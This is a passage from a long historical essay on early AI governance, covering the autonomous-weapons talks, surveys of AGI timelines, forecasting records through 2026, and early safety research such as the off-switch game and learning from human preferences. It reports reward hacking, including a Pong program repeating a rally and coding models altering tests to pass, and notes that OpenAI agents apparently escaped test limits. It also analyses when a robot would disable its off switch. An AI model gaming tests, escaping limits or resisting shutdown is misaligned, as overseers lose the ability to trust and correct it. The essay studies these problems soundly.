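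Several of the Parliament's ideas returned in other forms. The AI Act of 2024 provides for a public register of high-risk systems and an AI Office inside the Commission. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to goods sold from 9 December 2026. The AI Act also places duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, and its preamble mentions the problem of controlling such models. The Act therefore covers part of the danger described in Delvaux's deleted sentence, but the EU adopted it only after such models were on the market.

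### The weapons letter

Autonomous weapons were on the UN's agenda before Hawking and Musk commented on them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols restricting particular weapons. The members held their first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014 and a second in April 2015.

The weapons letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires that July. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it when Tegmark announced it in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). By the following January, 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed. Signatories included Hawking, Musk and Hassabis. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*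 (2015) described it as a letter to the United Nations, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped it would "help move the UN talks along".

The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. A small armed drone that searches for people matching a description would count, while a remotely piloted drone would not. They expected such weapons to be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would not need rare and expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them once one had started. Computer Weekly's *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race* quotes their prediction that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They warned that terrorists, dictators and warlords would soon be able to buy them on the black market. They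 therefore called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" before an arms race began.

They also had a professional motive. In the text that Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprints, they worried that such weapons could create "a major public backlash against AI" and so deprive society of its benefits. They pointed to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which Russell and Tegmark later cited against ITIF, and to the treaty against blinding lasers, which most physicists had supported. The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015), published with the letter, added that armies could still use any defensive technologies they liked.

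The letter warned of a different danger from the one in Hawking's BBC interview. It is about machines that kill the people their owners want dead, and these machines need not be very intelligent or escape control. Reporters sometimes confused the two dangers. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, wrote that ITIF had nominated Musk and Hawking for its Luddite Award because they signed this letter, but ITIF had listed the opponents of killer robots as a separate nominee.

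### Objections to a ban

The roboticist Ron Arkin of Georgia Tech had long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they do not panic or want revenge. The AAAI scheduled a debate between him and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch for its conference in January 2015, six months before the letter (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015)). Arkin's argument concerns what a well-made weapon could do in a law-abiding army, and does not address the signatories' fear that people who want to commit atrocities would get cheap copies.

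The argument for a ban is weak on enforcement. If autonomous weapons need no special materials, an arms race is likely, but inspectors also have little to look for, and an army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software. A ban might still do some good by keeping large arms manufacturers out of the business. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent only up to a point, because few armies had much use for such weapons.

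Britain opposed new rules. In November 2015 its delegation told the convention's members that it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted this statement without endorsing or criticising it. The government thought it was enough to rely on international humanitarian law, which already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Lord Ashton of Hyde, a minister, repeated this position in April 2018 and said that the law had been adequate for submarines and aeroplanes.

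The government also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harmful weapons, had told the MPs that a person should specify each target. His group wanted officials to explain what form this control would take. The group was right to ask, because existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not define how much a commander must understand or decide before a machine fires.

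In 2018 the Lords committee on AI also warned that Britain was "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", because its definition of an autonomous weapon differed from those of most other NATO countries (PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*). The Ministry of Defence applied the term only to systems able to understand a commander's broader intent. No such system existed, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any system that its allies called autonomous.

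### The talks, and a centre in The Hague

The convention's members agreed in December 2016 to move from informal meetings to a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a stronger result.

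In 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Supporters of a treaty, frustrated with the talks in Geneva, also turned to the General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries voted there for further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against and 15 countries abstained. But no treaty restricting autonomous weapons was in force when the review conference met, more than twelve years after the first expert meeting. A new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it.

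The warnings about superintelligence reached the UN more directly on 14 October 2015, when Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at its New York headquarters. Georgia's mission hosted the event with UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, which had just begun a programme on AI. In 2017 UNICRI followed this with a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. Bostrom had talked about the future of humanity, but the centre has mostly worked on crime because that is UNICRI's field. Much of its work has been with Interpol and national police forces, on how criminals might misuse AI and how officers can use it responsibly. It has no authority over the companies that develop AI.

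### Why robots and weapons came first

Lawmakers could define a robot or a weapon. The signatories of the weapons letter defined autonomous weapons by what they did. The European Parliament listed the features of a "smart robot", including "at least a minor physical support", so a superintelligent program running in a data centre would arguably not have qualified. The Parliament also asked for a law on developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, which excluded anything that most experts expected later.

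Existing institutions could also take up these subjects. The EU's product liability law dated from 1985, and the weapons convention had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them in war. Altman, by contrast, had needed to propose a new agency. Liability law, like the American drone rules, suits small and frequent accidents. It could not deal with an extinction, because nobody would be left to claim and insurers would have no experience from which to price the risk. Preventing extinction would mean supervising the development of AGI, which neither the MPs nor the European Parliament proposed.

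The campaigners' own requests mattered at least as much. Russell wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but for superintelligence he wanted research. The safety groups asked the British MPs for a commission. As in Washington, politicians who took the long-term danger seriously had no draft rule to consider.

The weapons talks show that a clear definition did not guarantee a rule. Superintelligence still had no clear definition ten years later, but AI was far more capable and the subject had reached the agenda. By December 2025 a British minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, was writing that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". In January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Warnock inquiry came up again as a model in the same debate,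 which is reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

The government answered that month that it would rely on its AI Security Institute to look for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", while existing regulators dealt with AI in their own sectors (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the successor to the 2016 committee, asked the minister for AI for an update on a more immediate problem. According to the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July.

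## How near was advanced AI?

LeCun, Ng and the White House officials set the long-term danger aside partly because they thought AGI was at least decades away. Nobody could measure how far away it was, so the best available evidence was what AI researchers expected. Two teams asked them, one shortly before the warnings and one shortly after.

### What researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They ran the survey in 2012 and 2013 and published a short version of the results in 2014. The survey went to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people they approached,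 170 replied. Each gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely to exist.

The median year for even odds was 2040, which the White House report later quoted. But 72 of the 170 replies came from participants in the AGI conferences, who wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence. Only 29 came from the most cited authors, and their median was 2050. People who thought the question foolish may also have ignored the email. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the other non-respondents thought.

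*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of a more uniform group, conducted in May and June 2016 with support from FLI and Open Philanthropy. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. It used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

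| Survey and question | 10 per cent likely by | 50 per cent likely by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all four groups, most professions | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2012–13, most cited authors, most professions | 2024 | 2050 |
| 2016, every task | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2016, every occupation | 2036 | 2138 |

The dates for 2012–13 are medians, while those for 2016 come from averaging the respondents' probabilities.

The last two rows should be nearly the same, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job. But when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, the date for even odds was 77 years later. A smaller change in wording also affected the dates. Respondents who were asked to name the year by which AI would reach a given probability gave earlier dates than those who were asked for the probability by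 a given year, although the two questions are logically equivalent. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their dates probably lean early.

Answers also varied widely with respondents' backgrounds. Those who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Because the answers depended so much on who was asked and how, neither survey could support a precise date. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that they wanted to gauge opinion, not produce well-founded predictions.

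The surveys still help in judging how much confidence was justified. Altman thought superintelligence was probably decades away, and LeCun said much the same about AI like the talking software in *Her*. Hassabis told a reporter in 2014 that DeepMind was still playing Atari games. These views were close to the middle of expert opinion. The White House officials went further and called AGI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. Yet the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed that summer gave a 10 per cent chance of an achievement more demanding than AGI by 2025. Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" was even further from what most of the field expected.

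### A history essay, and other tests

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, so their respondents' forecasts can be checked against events. One milestone was writing an essay for a high-school history class that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector. Their sample question was how the whaling industry had affected the industrial revolution.

Forty-two researchers considered this milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rose over time, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent after 9.6 years, or early in 2026. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts the milestone as achieved in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, about six and a half years after the survey, or roughly two thirds of the expected time.

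One early milestone does not prove much, because even if forecasters are well calibrated, half of all events should happen before their median dates. Other milestones came late. The respondents expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within three years and to fold laundry as well as a shop worker within six. Neither had happened by 2023, when Asterisk reviewed the whole list and judged that the experts had got the pace "just right". But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. These conclusions could both be right, because forecasts that are too late for language and too early for physical work can still be accurate on average.

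Go is a less clear case because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey. Grace and colleagues therefore asked a harder question, when a machine would beat the best players after practising on no more games than those players had. They estimated that AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034.

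The largest error was in mathematics. The 2016 respondents did not expect AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top journals until about 2059. Researchers' forecasts had hardly changed by December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a survey from that month in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The 2016 milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, whereas people had already posed these problems. Even so, the forecast was wrong by decades about proving theorems, which most mathematicians would have called the hard part.

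### The record to late 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

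Todd included his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He attributed part of the error to treating the scores as if they rose in a straight line. Progress actually followed a curve on which going from 2 to 4 per cent was as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score could be much closer to a high one than it appeared.

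Not every forecaster was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The one large underestimate was for hacking skill. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected too much progress in its scenario AI 2027, in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Todd and most of the forecasters he scored were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

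The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, to find a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the tests to tasks that take people far longer, and to more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon had doubled every four months in the original results, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

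The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of more than two in either direction. This uncertainty makes forecasting difficult, as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative.

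Equal steps on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbed steadily for tasks longer than half an hour. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the gains since early 2025 more impressive, because they all lie in the range where difficulty climbs steadily.

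A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. A computer can check the answers to most of them, so developers can train a model intensively on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training works best. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

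The day after METR's update, Ramez Naam, who had gathered the sceptics' views in 2015, published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He compared extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about AI's work inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Office work is messier than a test, so METR's measurements and the companies' could both be accurate, but forecasting when AI will replace researchers requires the companies' figures.

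### Dates still ahead

METR had also recently examined progress inside Anthropic. METR staff estimated that the company was advancing AI about twice as fast as it had historically, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which is the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. A doubling is still far from an explosion, and the acceleration could level off, as LeCun and Littman expected.

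The estimate persuaded the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model of AI progress had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the member who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

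These dates are less certain than the record of past progress. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, and its earlier scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred. Its main evidence concerns a single company, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates as late as mid-2028.

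Even if they are wrong by ten years, the contrast with 2016 is large. Grace and colleagues asked then when machines could do an AI researcher's job. The median answers ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to about 124 years among those who had studied in North America.

### Could preparation wait?

Nobody had built AGI by the end of 2026, so a forecast of 2040 or the White House's figure of 20 years may still prove correct. But AI has advanced much faster than most forecasts from 2014 to 2016 implied, especially in mathematics and programming, and Ng's estimate of hundreds of years now looks very unlikely. Policies that relied on having several decades to prepare were riskier than their supporters thought.

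Anyone who read past the medians could have seen this risk at the time, because respondents to both surveys had put roughly a 10 per cent chance on human-level AI by the early or mid 2020s. Governments usually plan for a flood that has a one in ten chance of happening within ten years, even if it is more likely to happen later.

Fast progress does not show that the feared loss of control will happen. Hawking and Bostrom's conclusion also depended on what goals advanced systems would have and whether people could correct them, and a time horizon does not measure either of these. If advanced AI arrives soon, that mainly leaves people less time to learn the answers.

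The case for early research did not depend on advanced AI being near, because Russell and Tegmark had based it on a small chance of catastrophe. Many researchers who expected a long wait agreed at least in part. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 per cent thought that Russell's argument about badly chosen goals pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and 48 per cent wanted society to give a higher priority to reducing the risks of AI, while 12 per cent wanted a lower one. Most of them still put other problems in the field first. Someone who held all these views would have held back in 2016 because they doubted what such research could achieve so early.

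## Could useful safety research be done in 2015?

Andrew Ng thought AGI was far away and said he did not know how to work productively on its dangers. In March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), he told a conference in San Francisco that he did not object to committees studying the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". The signatories of the January letter believed that researchers could start on concrete problems at once. The 2015 grants funded such work, and enough time has passed to see which results anyone uses.

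### What the grants produced

The 37 teams published quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. The institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) adds 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops. The count of 43 peer-reviewed papers seems high, because the institute's own list of publications for 2016 includes working papers and a technical report.

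Much of this work was ordinary computer science that bore on reliability. Percy Liang's group at Stanford, for example, worked out how a program could answer only when every rule that fitted its training examples gave the same answer, and otherwise report that it was uncertain. Owain Evans and his colleagues produced, as Evans had proposed, a method for inferring what people want even when they are ignorant or inconsistent.

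Bostrom's centre, which had the largest grant, worked on both policy and engineering. His Future of Humanity Institute released three papers on openness, policy and strategy in 2016 and hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher for the centre, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*. Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote the "kill switch" paper that British MPs cited. Their method makes a machine ignore interruptions when it learns.

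MIRI's researchers studied how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. For example, a computer might need to estimate the odds for a distant digit of π before it has time to calculate that digit. They hoped this technique, called logical induction, would eventually help a machine judge whether to trust a successor too complex for it to analyse fully.

Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, planned to compare the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. The project is best known for the 2016 survey of AI researchers' forecasts, but the summary of its proposal on the Future of Life Institute's website does not mention a survey.

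### A robot unsure of its goal

Russell's grant at Berkeley helped to pay for the best-known theoretical result, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot that watched people and adopted their goals might notice that they want coffee in the morning and start wanting coffee itself. To avoid this, the paper described a game in which a person and a robot both score points when the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is.

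In their example, the person values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that *θ* is below 0.5. It estimates *θ* at 0.25, the middle of that range, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

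When both players use the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A good teacher therefore behaves differently from an expert working alone, and a robot that assumes it is watching an expert will misread her. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, using a program in place of the person. The robot learned more from demonstrations meant to teach than from those of an expert working alone.

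The same four researchers then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 5, because a person who knows what she wants will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

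This partly answers Yann LeCun, who saw no reason for a machine to preserve itself unless somebody built it to. A robot that is certain of its goal may well have a reason to preserve itself, since, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Making the robot uncertain about its goal can remove that reason.

But the result also depends on the person's judgement. In the example above, if she chose wrongly more than three times in eight, the robot would do better to act without asking. The researchers suggested that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might regard every adult the same way, and it would have less doubt about people's wishes as it learned more about them. Theorists are still revising the model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a robot has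 less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The most direct answer to Ng came in June 2016, when researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They looked for problems "ready for experimentation today". They thought discussing superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents with existing machine learning methods. They illustrated each problem with an office cleaning robot.

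| Problem | Example | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The goal omits things people care about |
| Reward hacking | The robot covers up a mess so that it cannot see it | The goal has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and cannot ask about every object | Checking with people is too expensive to do often |
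| Safe exploration | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The robot learns by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | The robot uses habits from the office on a factory floor | Training did not cover the new setting |

The vase shows why these problems needed research. A designer could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would try to stop people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box is dangerous if it suddenly does nothing. Another idea is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings, but one standard measure counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single bit, the smallest unit of information. A robot penalised for influence might also smash the vase now to remove its option of smashing it later.

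These are small, well-defined problems, and other researchers worked on them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes simulated test worlds, including one where a program must reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. It also describes a method that avoids some side effects by treating the stated goal as incomplete. Eight years after the original paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain accidents.

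### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for tasks in which people can recognise success but cannot easily define or demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs in four steps, which ran side by side:

1. The program acts in a game or simulation and produces video clips one or two seconds long.
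2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour that people choose.
4. The program changes its behaviour to earn higher scores from the predictor, which produces new clips to compare.

If the predictor gives two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the estimated probability that a person will prefer the first is e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor's scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, much as chess ratings are adjusted to fit the results of games.

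People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did. To save more of their time, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictions differed most. Christiano had described this approach the previous September. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that people could concentrate on a machine's "most interesting and informative decisions". Choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks.

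With 700 human judgements, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robotics tasks, without the program ever seeing the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 judgements each, were mixed. The program did better than ordinary training at the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it could not pass the first level of Q*bert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 judgements in less than an hour. The researchers made the backflip judgements themselves, while contractors judged most of the standard tasks.

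The experiments also produced a case of reward hacking. In one test, software that knew the true score replaced the human judges and made all its comparisons at the start of training. A program trained on these comparisons to play the table tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep judging a program's behaviour as it changes.

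### What is still in use

Developers use learning from preferences more than any other part of this work. OpenAI adapted it to language models by asking people to compare written answers instead of video clips, and used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Before the comparisons, people wrote example answers for the model to imitate. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had already combined such demonstrations with comparisons. Other large developers adopted similar methods. By 2025 they were also using AI to judge answers and, in mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a computer could check.

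Christiano had also expected AI judges. He told FLI in 2016 that a less capable system could examine a more capable one's decisions under human supervision, and that the two could help people train the next system. Companies now do something similar, partly because human judgements are slow and expensive. He also worried that successive systems might drift from human values without anyone noticing, and nobody has solved that problem.

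Reward hacking is now a familiar problem for engineers. Some models trained to write code have learned to pass tests by changing the tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found aspects that the original framework had missed. The formulas for penalising side effects have had little influence on chatbot training, but the problem matters again now that AI agents can delete files and send emails.

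The theoretical work has had much less practical use. Logical induction plays no part in how companies train their models. The cooperative game remains mainly a way of thinking about the problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger versions of the game, including one about cooking, but described this as "still far" from handling human values in the real world. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their own method could be seen as a special case of the game, in which the person can only state preferences. But their program tries to maximise the predictor's score without maintaining any uncertainty about what people want, so the reassuring result about the off switch does not apply to it.

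### How much credit do the grants deserve?

The fullest assessment of the grants is *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), by Open Philanthropy, their other funder. It is quite critical, though not entirely independent, because Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition, supplied many of its judgements, and FLI's staff reviewed it before publication. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed to him worth funding and unlikely to have happened otherwise, though he had little confidence in these judgements.

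Open Philanthropy also doubted that all the money had made a difference. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. The same was probably true of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might relabel work they already planned to do as safety research. Many of the grants were also small, giving three-year projects about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student.

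The lasting results are hard to credit to the grants. FLI was one of several funders of the cooperative game, along with the US Defense Department's research agency. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, two of whom held 2015 grants, but Jacob Steinhardt's was for a summer programme and Christiano's was small. Christiano and colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the preferences paper, and did not mention FLI. They also listed many earlier experiments in learning from human ratings and comparisons, so somebody would probably have applied these techniques to deep learning before long.

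The grants may have done more through the people they brought into the field. In 2016 Jan Leike wrote an abstract paper on game theory with two MIRI researchers under Fallenstein's grant, and the next year he co-wrote the preferences paper. Dario Amodei reviewed applications for the grants before he worked on "Concrete Problems" or the preferences paper. Open Philanthropy thought its involvement might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but was not confident. It did think that Steinhardt's grant-supported workshop at a leading machine learning conference had helped the field.

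Partly because of the January letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who pressed for language like FLI's in a call for research proposals. By the end of 2017, FLI thought near-term safety research was established enough that it restricted its second round of grants to AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million and that FLI awarded $2 million.

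### Did early theory study the wrong machines?

Much of the early theory described an agent that has an explicit goal and works out the best action to achieve it. Modern language models are large neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training, and nobody writes down their goals in a form that could be used in a theorem. Nate Soares, who helped write MIRI's research agenda, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that today's AIs are "grown rather than crafted".

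Some grantees saw this weakness at the time. A Swiss team objected in its proposal that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines needed such unrealistic assumptions that they ended up "not proving much at all". The team wanted instead to test machines as they learned from experience. Another team did not expect superintelligence to use the designs of 2015, and proposed to study how much effort should go into methods for particular designs.

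Theorists can reply that they were studying incentives, which do not depend on how engineers build a machine. The off-switch argument, for example, applies to anything that pursues a goal competently. This is a fair defence of the theory as a warning but a weaker one of its use in engineering, because nobody knows how to give a neural network the right kind of doubt about its goals. Soares thinks superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so he regards the gap between theory and practice as a reason for alarm.

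Ng was therefore right that researchers in 2015 could not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but wrong if he meant that they could do nothing useful. Methods for learning from people's comparisons dated from 2011 and 2012, and DeepMind had shown in 2013 that deep networks could learn Atari games. Someone could have started to combine the two in 2015. The lack of deep learning among the grants looks like a larger mistake in hindsight, since the most useful results came from deep learning experiments.

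### Did safety research make AI more capable?

FLI had ruled out grants for work that aimed only to make AI more capable, but such work was hard to distinguish from safety research. FLI's list of safety publications for 2016 includes a paper by Aijun Bai and Russell on grouping similar situations so that a program can plan further ahead. Better planning would help almost any AI system, including unsafe ones.

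The preferences paper raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a way to train machines on poorly defined goals would "greatly expand the possible impact" of deep reinforcement learning, and it did. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. ChatGPT then drew a great deal of money and competition into the field. Critics can reasonably argue that this safety technique shortened the time left to solve the harder problems.

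One reply is that safety research was meant to make machines do what people want, which is bound to make them more useful. Researchers also need to test their methods on capable systems, because some failures, such as the endless game of Pong, appear only in practice. Another reply is that companies had strong commercial reasons to develop the technique themselves. This is probably true, but it means safety researchers deserve less credit for the technique as well as less blame.

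## Did company oversight hold?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted oversight bodies because they expected commercial pressure to threaten safety. A company's promise to limit itself means little until the company has to give up money or power to keep it. By late 2026, DeepMind, OpenAI and a younger company, Anthropic, had all faced that test.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

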